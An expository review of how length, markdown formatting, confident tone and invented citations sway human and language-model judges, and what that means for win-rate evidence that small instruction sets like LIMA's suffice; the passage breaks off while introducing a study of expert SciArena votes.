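# Length and Style Bias in Judging Language Models Tuned on Small Instruction Sets

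## How small-data tuned models are compared

A large language model starts as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of raw text to predict the next token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one). A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer, more questions, or one phrase repeated many times. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of instructions and answers to make it behave more like an assistant. Companies that sell assistants usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training that uses people's choices between alternative answers.

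Instruction-tuning sets have often contained tens of thousands to millions of examples. From 2023 on, several research groups reported that about a thousand well-chosen examples work as well or better. If they are right, small-data tuning (roughly one thousand to ten thousand examples) makes a capable assistant cheap to build. But most of the evidence comes from people or other language models choosing between two answers. Both tend to favour longer, better formatted or more confident answers, which a small training set can teach a model to write.

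### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program can mark a fixed-answer benchmark, such as a multiple-choice exam, against an answer key. Requests to plan a trip or write an invitation have no such key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that a rule-based program can hardly assess answers to these requests, and that older metrics, which measure similarity to a reference answer, do not work on them either. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write that references are a problem because it is hard to collect enough of them to cover all the valid answers.

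Fixed-answer benchmarks also miss much of what instruction tuning changes. Zheng and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, the same model tuned on conversations, for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B produced three nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna-13B wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. Most readers would probably prefer Vicuna's answer, even though the LLaMA base models do respectably on conventional benchmarks.

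Researchers have a judge, either a human rater or a model such as GPT-4, evaluate the models' open-ended answers. The judge usually sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to a fixed opponent's.

### The LIMA result

The leading small-data claim comes from *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Zhou and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without RLHF, and called the result LIMA. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of five other models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, and a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues built by tuning the same base model on 52,000 examples. Each model answered each of 300 test prompts once. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the prompts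 and took the other 70 from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit.

Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, to Bard's in 58% and to DaVinci003's in 65%. The results were much the same when GPT-4 was the judge, and its verdicts matched the crowd workers' about as often as human raters matched one another. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and 25 were excellent.

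*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* argues from these results for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use with users. The paper acknowledges that the LIMA model is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a poor answer. It also acknowledges that the people who wrote the test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote training prompts, so the two sets share some assumptions.

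### Ties and win rates

All three headline percentages include ties. The crowd workers had three options: answer A is significantly better, answer B is significantly better, or neither is. "Equal" in the headline means that a rater chose the third option, but that rater may still have thought one answer was slightly better.

The result can depend heavily on how ties are counted. If a model wins on 20 of 100 prompts, ties on 25 and loses on 55, its score is 20% when only wins count, 32.5% when each tie counts as half a win, and 45% when each tie counts as a full win. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the last might think the contest was close.

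LIMA's comparison with GPT-4 was almost identical to this one. The forum critique *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, which objects to grouping "equivalent" with "preferred", transcribes the wins and losses from the chart in the LIMA paper. The remaining columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Opponent | LIMA wins | Ties | LIMA loses | Ties as half a win | Ties left out | Ties as successes |
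|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 63.5% | 67% | 74% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54.5% | 56% | 65% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45.5% | 44% | 58% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 35% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 30.5% | 24% | 43% |

How ties are counted matters most in the comparison with Bard. Raters judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than Bard's in 58% of cases, but they preferred Bard more often than they preferred LIMA. Counting ties the same way, LIMA scores 43% against GPT-4, and GPT-4 scores 82% against LIMA. LIMA's nine-point lead over DaVinci003 in the sample is not large, since its standard error is about five points if each of the 300 prompts counts as one independent verdict. LIMA's win over Alpaca is the best-supported result. It is also the most relevant to how much tuning data a model needs, because Alpaca has the same base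 model and was tuned on 52 times as much data.

Still, as one reply to the critique points out, a genuine 30% against GPT-4 was a substantial result for a model tuned on 1,000 examples, because GPT-4 was then the best model available.

A tie may mean that the two answers were equally good or that the judge was inconsistent. Model judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues show each pair in both orders. They count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie. When they gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers, its verdict stayed the same after the swap in only 65% of cases.

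These comparisons are still used. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares models tuned on a selected 10% of a dataset with a model tuned on all of it, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and LIMA's prompts as one of the test sets. The paper reports a "winning score", calculated by subtracting losses from wins, dividing by the number of prompts, and adding one. For the invented contest above, the score is (20 − 55)/100 + 1 = 0.65, which is twice the win rate when ties count as half a win. A score of 1 means wins and losses are equal, so 0.65 is a clear loss.

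### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

Much of the later evidence comes from two standard tests. *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed list of 805 instructions from five existing datasets. The model under test and a fixed opponent both answer every instruction, and a model judge compares the two answers, shown in random order. Identical answers count as half a win each.

The first version of AlpacaEval compared each model's answers with those of DaVinci003, using GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, as both opponent and judge, and it records the judge's probability of preferring each answer instead of a single choice. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Alpaca-7B, a small model tuned on the Alpaca data, has a win rate of 26.5% in the first version and 2.6% in the second, probably mostly because the opponent is so much stronger. AlpacaEval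 now also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, grades each model's replies without comparing them to another model's. It consists of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 grades every reply from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average over its 160 replies. Ties do not come up, but the grades depend on how the judge applies the scale, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. In their table, LLaMA-13B scores 2.61, Alpaca-13B 4.53, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and GPT-4 8.99.

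In that table, a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna tuned on about 3,000 selected conversations scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, against 6.00 for the same model tuned on roughly 77 times as many tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the base model scored 35.2, the model tuned on the small set 37.3, and the one tuned on the full set 47.1. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations "can quickly teach the model a style preferred by GPT-4" without much improving MMLU. This is a single comparison on a small model, but MT-Bench alone would suggest that the extra data made almost no difference.

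### How style entered LIMA's training set

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts and selected answers for uniformity. Two fifths of the examples come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers kept only answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped those that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They removed links and images but kept code blocks and lists. Another fifth of the examples are how-to articles from wikiHow, which are divided into parts and steps.

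They wrote 200 more answers themselves, in what they describe as a uniform tone suited to a helpful assistant. Many of these answers begin by acknowledging the question and then answer it. Preliminary experiments had suggested that this format improved the model.

| Source of training answers | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
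| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| Written by the LIMA authors | 200 | 334 |
| Reddit stories and poems | 150 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions (language tasks) | 50 | 92 |

Going by these averages, wikiHow supplies a fifth of the examples and a little over half of the answer text. Answers across the whole set average about 685 tokens, or several paragraphs.

Style was also a factor in the experiments that Zhou and colleagues ran to explain their result. They tuned 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtered Stack Exchange data beat unfiltered data by half a point, which they attribute to quality. But the filter also selects for length and impersonal tone, and the grading instructions reserve the top mark for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. They used the same grader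 when they found that up to 16 times more data brought no improvement. A model could learn a great deal from the additional examples without scoring higher on this scale.

### Bias and legitimate preference

A judge may be responding to at least three features of an answer's presentation: its length, its formatting (headings, lists, bold type) and how confident it sounds. These often occur together but can vary separately. For example, a long answer can be unformatted and full of doubts.

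Length bias is the part of a judge's preference for longer answers that the content does not justify, and style bias is the corresponding part of the preference for formatting, fluency and confident tone. Such preferences can be justified. LIMA's answer to a request for a shakshuka recipe, for example, gives quantities and numbered steps, and anyone who means to cook would rightly prefer it to a one-line description of the dish.

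Raw preference data cannot show how much of the preference for longer answers is justified. When two answers differed noticeably in length, the first AlpacaEval judge chose the longer one 68% of the time, and human raters did so 64% of the time. When only one answer contained a list, they chose it 69% and 61% of the time, respectively. Always picking the longer answer matches the majority of human raters in 62.2% of cases, nearly as often as a single human rater does (65.7%). But this would also be true if longer answers were better on the whole. Li and colleagues suspect a flaw in their crowd-work procedure more than a real human bias, though they noticed that their raters tended to put style above factual accuracy.

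Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence, because the model stays the same. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary, its AlpacaEval win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. The two prompts produced scores 41 points apart with no change in the model's capability. Part of that difference may be legitimate, since a terse answer can leave out something useful.

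*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats the quality that a judge sees as the sum of "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which grows with length. In its tests, repeating the same GPT-4 answer three times lowered the win rate below 50%, as did padding an answer with unrelated detail. Asking GPT-4 for thorough answers raised the win rate. These results suggest that a model judge does not reward length itself, and that length works mainly through the information it adds. I would not call the preference justified, though, because the paper measures information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is, and unpredictable text can be useless to the person who asked.

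The same difficulty applies to LIMA. Under the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the substance of an answer comes from the base model and tuning supplies only the style. A judge who rewards style will prefer the tuned model if the hypothesis is true, and may well prefer it even if the substance is missing. LIMA may have beaten Alpaca because a thousand good examples draw out more of what the base model knows than 52,000 mediocre ones do, or because the thousand examples teach it to write the kind of answer that judges like. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the small-data models would fare if their answers had no advantage in length, formatting or tone.

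## What model judges reward when the content stays the same

The most direct way to test whether a judge rewards presentation is to change an answer's presentation, keep its content the same and ask for a new verdict. Some researchers pair an answer with a restyled copy of itself to see whether style breaks ties. A fair judge should rate the two equally. Others take a good answer and a bad one and give the bad one extra length, headings or a confident tone, to see whether style can outweigh a real difference in quality. A fair judge should still pick the good answer.

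Both designs depend on the edit leaving the content unchanged, and a language model usually does the editing. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), for example, changes the length, tone or citations of an answer but keeps its conclusion. A check with human raters found no measurable difference in quality, though similar checks in some other studies had less favorable results.

### Padding

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They took 23 answers to MT-Bench questions that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 (an early Anthropic model) each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The judges always called a tie when the two answers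 were identical, so they could recognise equality in the simplest case.

Twenty-three answers are too few to give exact rates, but the gap between 21 failures and two is too wide to be chance. GPT-4's result matters most because GPT-4 was LIMA's model judge and the first AlpacaEval judge. The result is narrow, though, because the padding only repeated what the answer already contained. GPT-4 Turbo did favour its own answers when they were written in response to a prompt that asked for more detail.

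Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, looked for the point at which length begins to affect a judge's accuracy. They trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, as a judge on 268,000 examples of preference data and tested it on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better but the other is often more attractive on the surface. The judge's accuracy dropped once the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. This result comes from one small judge, so it does not establish a general threshold. The pairs were also separate answers rather than edited versions of each other, so the long bad answers may have been harder to recognise as bad for reasons other than length.

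Park and colleagues also assembled 80 pairs by hand, 17 of them to test for length bias, and showed each pair in both orders. On the length pairs, GPT-4o picked the better answer 91.2% of the time, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct 61.8%, GPT-3.5 20.6% and LLaMA-2-Chat-70B 0%. They suspect that judges trained for the task have this bias partly because GPT-4, whose answers tend to be long, wrote most of the preferred answers in their training sets. They also warn that models under evaluation may rarely produce answers as deceptive as the ones in the test.

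### Markdown and elaboration at equal content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested formatting and length separately. For the formatting test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range Google model, wrote 50 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was in plain prose. Five judges saw every pair in both orders and could choose either answer or a tie.

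The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It runs from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always markdown), and 0 means no overall preference. For a judge that never calls a tie, +0.76 means it picks markdown 88% of the time.

Another 50 pairs tested length. Each had a base answer and an expansion meant to elaborate without adding facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The score works the same way, with positive values showing a preference for the longer answer. A further 25 pairs each had a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer really was better.

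| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter, same facts | Picks the full answer over the cut one | Picks markdown in the 30 pairs that people also judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% | 53% |

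Four of the five judges clearly prefer markdown, but the judges differ on length. Llama and the two Gemini models lean towards the longer answer, while GPT-4o and Claude lean slightly towards the shorter one. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference, and the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was actually shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by actual length.

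The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, the markdown score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the same request raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26.

Some of the preference for markdown may be legitimate, because a calculation is easier to follow when each step has its own line, while bullet points don't improve a story. On the maths and reasoning questions, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Each of these figures is based on only 20 verdicts.

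Soumik therefore asked people to choose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs. Two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer, chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what would be expected by chance. Soumik discarded the answers of a third annotator, who had picked the first option every time.

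This is a very small check, and one of the annotators designed the study. The 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% far outside the range and Llama's 73% barely outside it. The check supports calling most of the Gemini preference a bias, but it is much weaker evidence about Llama.

### When the better-presented answer is worse

A judge that uses formatting to break ties may still detect a mistake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested this with pairs of answers that people had ranked. They had a language model add a stylistic trait to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They kept only the edited pairs on which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human ranking. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit.

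| Judge | Length (291 pairs) | Formatting (304 pairs) | Assertive tone (351 pairs) | Cited authorities (380 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |

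All the later models do better than GPT-3.5 on every trait, and length is the most damaging edit for all of them except Claude. The percentages overstate the effect of style on the stronger judges, because edits also turn wrong verdicts into right ones. Across the study's 12 kinds of edit, which include changes to the order of the answers, Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about two points of accuracy. GPT-3.5's changed from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of more than 21 points. Much of Claude's apparent bias may therefore be inconsistency on close pairs. The filter also favours judges that resemble Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it removed the pairs that Gemini got wrong.

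In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on questions with known answers. To test the effect of a confident tone, they had a model rewrite wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and correct answers with phrases such as "It is possible that". Across 500 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Formatting also did little harm. When wrong maths solutions had step headings and typeset equations and the correct ones were plain text, the three judges were right 97.6%, 91.2% and 95.2% of the time, respectively.

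Invented citations misled the judges much more. When the wrong answer cited fictitious studies and institutions, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma, which is no better than guessing. Yin and colleagues report accuracy only for edited pairs, so the judges might have made some of these errors without the citations. But they did far better on the confidence pairs, which came from the same source of questions. Adding a warning about authority bias to the judge's instructions also raised Claude's accuracy to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%, so the judges must have been able to reject many of the answers that had misled them.

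A citation is partly a matter of style, but it also implies that evidence exists, so a judge that cannot look up the source has some reason to give it weight. A model that learned a scholarly tone from a small dataset could still get higher scores this way without knowing any more.

Research proposals are closer to the open-ended requests in LIMA's test set. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had a language model write 15 variants of each. Nine keep the substance, including a verbose one, an overconfident one and one that combines several kinds of hype. The other six add substance, remove it or introduce flaws.

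Judges scored each variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Among four general-purpose judges, scores for a restyled idea differed from those for a neutral paraphrase by 0.57 points on average, and clarity scores differed by 1.19. These are absolute differences, so they show that scores change with style but not whether verbose or overconfident versions score higher. They also include random variation between gradings. Human annotators found that 37 of 40 verbose rewrites and 35 of 40 of the most heavily hyped rewrites kept the substance, so a few of the differences may reflect changes in substance.

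Ji and colleagues also compared strong ideas in plain language with weak ideas in persuasive language. The four judges gave the strong idea a higher score in only 55% of cases. This figure should not be compared with a 50% chance rate, because the measure counts ties as failures and a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1% without background literature, but it was almost as bad at telling sound ideas from flawed ones when both were in plain language, so it seems to have a general problem telling ideas apart. These results show unstable scoring and weak judgement of substance, but they do not establish that style outweighs substance.

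### What has changed since GPT-4

The strongest judges mostly resist simple padding. Yin and colleagues tested judges for length bias on 500 pairs of maths answers. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 94.0% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.0%, and Gemma, a smaller model, 76.4%. In 2023, too, only the strongest judge resisted padding.

Some newer models penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which developers use in RLHF to give each answer a single score. The researchers had a language model rewrite correct maths solutions at two to three times the length, with the same final answer. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct one was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. With the verbose solutions, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 84.9% to 71.0%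 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. A penalty of this size is also a bias, because it would count against a tuned model that writes long answers, however good they are.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested a larger group of judges. They had 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judge 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They contrast this with much larger effects in work from 2023.

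But Norman and colleagues did not edit any answers, and a correlation near zero does not establish that a judge ignores length. If better answers tend to be longer, even a fair judge should show a positive correlation. A judge that rewards useful detail and penalises padding could show no correlation. For example, Llama 3.3 70B has a correlation of 0.001 on MT-Bench, but its score for preferring the longer answer in Soumik's edited pairs is +0.44, the highest of the five judges there.

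The preference for markdown has persisted more than the preference for padding, at least in the judges that Soumik tested between April and June 2025, which are now more than a year old. The formatting results for Claude Opus 4.6 do not contradict Soumik's, because a judge can consistently choose markdown between two equally good answers and still reject a well-formatted mistake. But they do not show whether the newest models still use formatting to break ties. Fake citations are still a problem even for a strong judge from 2026, but a confident tone mostly is not when the answer contains a clear factual error.

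The reliability of LIMA's model-judged results and of the early AlpacaEval scores depends on GPT-4's preferences, so improvements in later judges do not make those results more reliable. The figures for one judge also cannot be applied to another, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ so much on the same markdown pairs.

### From a swayed verdict to a win rate

Editing an answer's style while keeping its content the same can show that style affects a judge's verdict. How much of a model's win rate comes from style also depends on how often its answers differ in style from its opponent's, and how often the two are close enough in substance for style to decide the verdict.

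Suppose a judge picks markdown over prose 88% of the time when content is equal. A tuned model uses markdown where its opponent uses prose on 60% of prompts, and the two answers are equally good on a third of those. On that 20% of all prompts, formatting raises the tuned model's expected win rate from 50% to 88%. If formatting makes no difference elsewhere, the overall gain is 0.20 × 38, or 7.6 points. The same bias would add nothing if both models formatted their answers alike, and 38 points if the answers were always equally good and only the tuned model used markdown.

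None of these experiments edited LIMA's answers, so the effect of presentation on its results is unknown. The comparison with Alpaca is probably the most susceptible to length and style bias, because two models with a shared base may often give answers that are similar in substance. LIMA had less to gain from length against GPT-4, which also writes long answers. A direct test would rewrite LIMA's and Alpaca's answers to a common length, format and tone, check that the content was preserved, and have GPT-4 judge them again. The change in win rate would estimate how much presentation had contributed.

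That test would still cover only the model judge. Crowd workers reached much the same verdicts on LIMA as GPT-4 did, and Soumik's two annotators had almost no preference between markdown and prose. If most people are like those two, formatting alone is unlikely to explain LIMA's results with human raters, though length and a confident tone still could.

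## What human raters miss in fluent and confident answers

The agreement between crowd workers and GPT-4 on LIMA is evidence that GPT-4 judges well only if people notice what a model judge overlooks, such as a false statement in a well-organised answer. Researchers have tested whether people do by comparing human ratings with scores on fixed-answer benchmarks, and by having people rate answers that contain known errors.

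### Models tuned to imitate ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether an open model could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from chat servers. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of this material.

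Seventy-one crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's. They chose the answer with the better "overall subjective quality" or called a tie, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 also counts ties as successes.

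The models did much worse on fixed-answer benchmarks. Tuning on the broad collection made them no better than the base model, and sometimes worse, on MMLU, HumanEval (a set of programming problems) and Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge). Adding more conversations did not help. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, and the LLaMA models scored as follows.

| Tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
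|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 question-answer pairs resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad collection did change the models' style. The next table compares their answers with one ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on how similar the answers could be.

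| Measure | Base model | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a program through rewards, but actor-critic methods add a critic, a component that estimates how promising a situation is. ChatGPT wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and most of it was right. The imitation model used the same layout and an equally confident tone, but it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues call the whole answer inaccurate. A reader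 new to the subject would have little reason to prefer ChatGPT's version.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concludes that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in fluent, confident answers. The evidence is indirect, because the raters and the benchmarks used different questions and the paper doesn't report checking the facts in all 255 pairs of answers. The researchers had removed coding prompts, which crowd workers could not review reliably, so the ratings couldn't reflect weak programming. Natural Questions requires an exact match, so a chatty answer can lose marks even when it contains the right fact. But that doesn't explain why the models also failed to improve on MMLU, where they only had to pick an option.

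The larger collections are too big to count as small data. The largest has 150 million tokens, about 200 times the size of LIMA's training set. The set of 6,000 question-answer pairs does count, and it raised accuracy by five points for the 7B model and seven for the 13B. Its answers were only a few words long, like those in the test, so the models may partly have learned the expected format. Even so, the result suggests that small-data tuning can improve more than presentation, at least on the narrow kind of question the examples covered.

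### Deliberately flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested raters on answers with known flaws. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each, covering six types at lengths of about 100 and 50 words. Some answers were correct. Others had one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, or read as if an English learner had written them, with mistakes in spelling or grammar. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

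Wu and Aji compared every version with every other in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged them. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200.

The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and only the gap between two ratings matters. If version A has rating R_A and version B has R_B, the expected score of A is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), counting a tie as half a win. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%.

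| Version (about 100 words unless stated) | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
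| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated the answer with several major errors about the same as the ungrammatical one and above the correct short answer, against which its expected score was 58%. Some of the errors were obvious. One flawed answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Compared with the correct long answer, halving the length lowered the rating by 121 points among crowd workers and 133 among experts. Several major errors lowered it by only 66 points among crowd workers but by 270 among experts, about four times as much. Careless reading could explain why the crowd workers' ratings fell in a narrow range, but it should shrink all the gaps alike, and the penalty for short answers was about the same in both groups. The experts' ratings are rough, since some versions appeared in as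 few as 28 of their comparisons.

GPT-4 did better than the crowd workers on major errors but was still far from reliable. It rated the long answer with several minor errors 110 points above the correct short one, and it rated answers with major factual errors above those with bad grammar. In its explanations, it sometimes pointed out an error in the longer answer and then chose that answer anyway.

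### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined the effect of tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave five language models a hidden instruction to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked the answers for factual errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

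| Tone instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in the cautious answers, and less than a tenth as often in the authoritative ones.

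The researchers' figures are probably based on about 60 answers or fewer for each tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance. They also knew what they were testing for and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain their lower error rate. None of this explains the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

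Inattention is not a good explanation either. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt, and the crowd workers rated them below the matching answer over 97% of the time. The researchers also told the workers who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. These workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, which may have been too little for much checking.

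A separate group of workers rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. Scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may seem more assertive because they are good. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. That comparison relied on the crowd workers' own error marks, so it probably understates how much raters care about errors they do notice.

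Recent model judges may be less swayed by confidence than crowd workers are. Yin and colleagues found that a confident tone rarely misled the model judges they tested, though their test questions had known answers.

### Raters with expertise, sources or better guidelines

People miss factual errors even when style doesn't mislead them. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of two long answers and tried to keep the style unchanged. Excluding ties, three annotators picked the accurate answer 76.83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some errors are therefore hard to spot whatever the style, and a confident tone makes them harder to spot.

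The best recent evidence on expert raters comes from SciArena, a website where researchers compare two models' answers to questions about scientific literature. Both models receive the same retrieved passages, and the site removes markdown before the researchers vote (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SciArena*). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. The voters had access to the cited sources.

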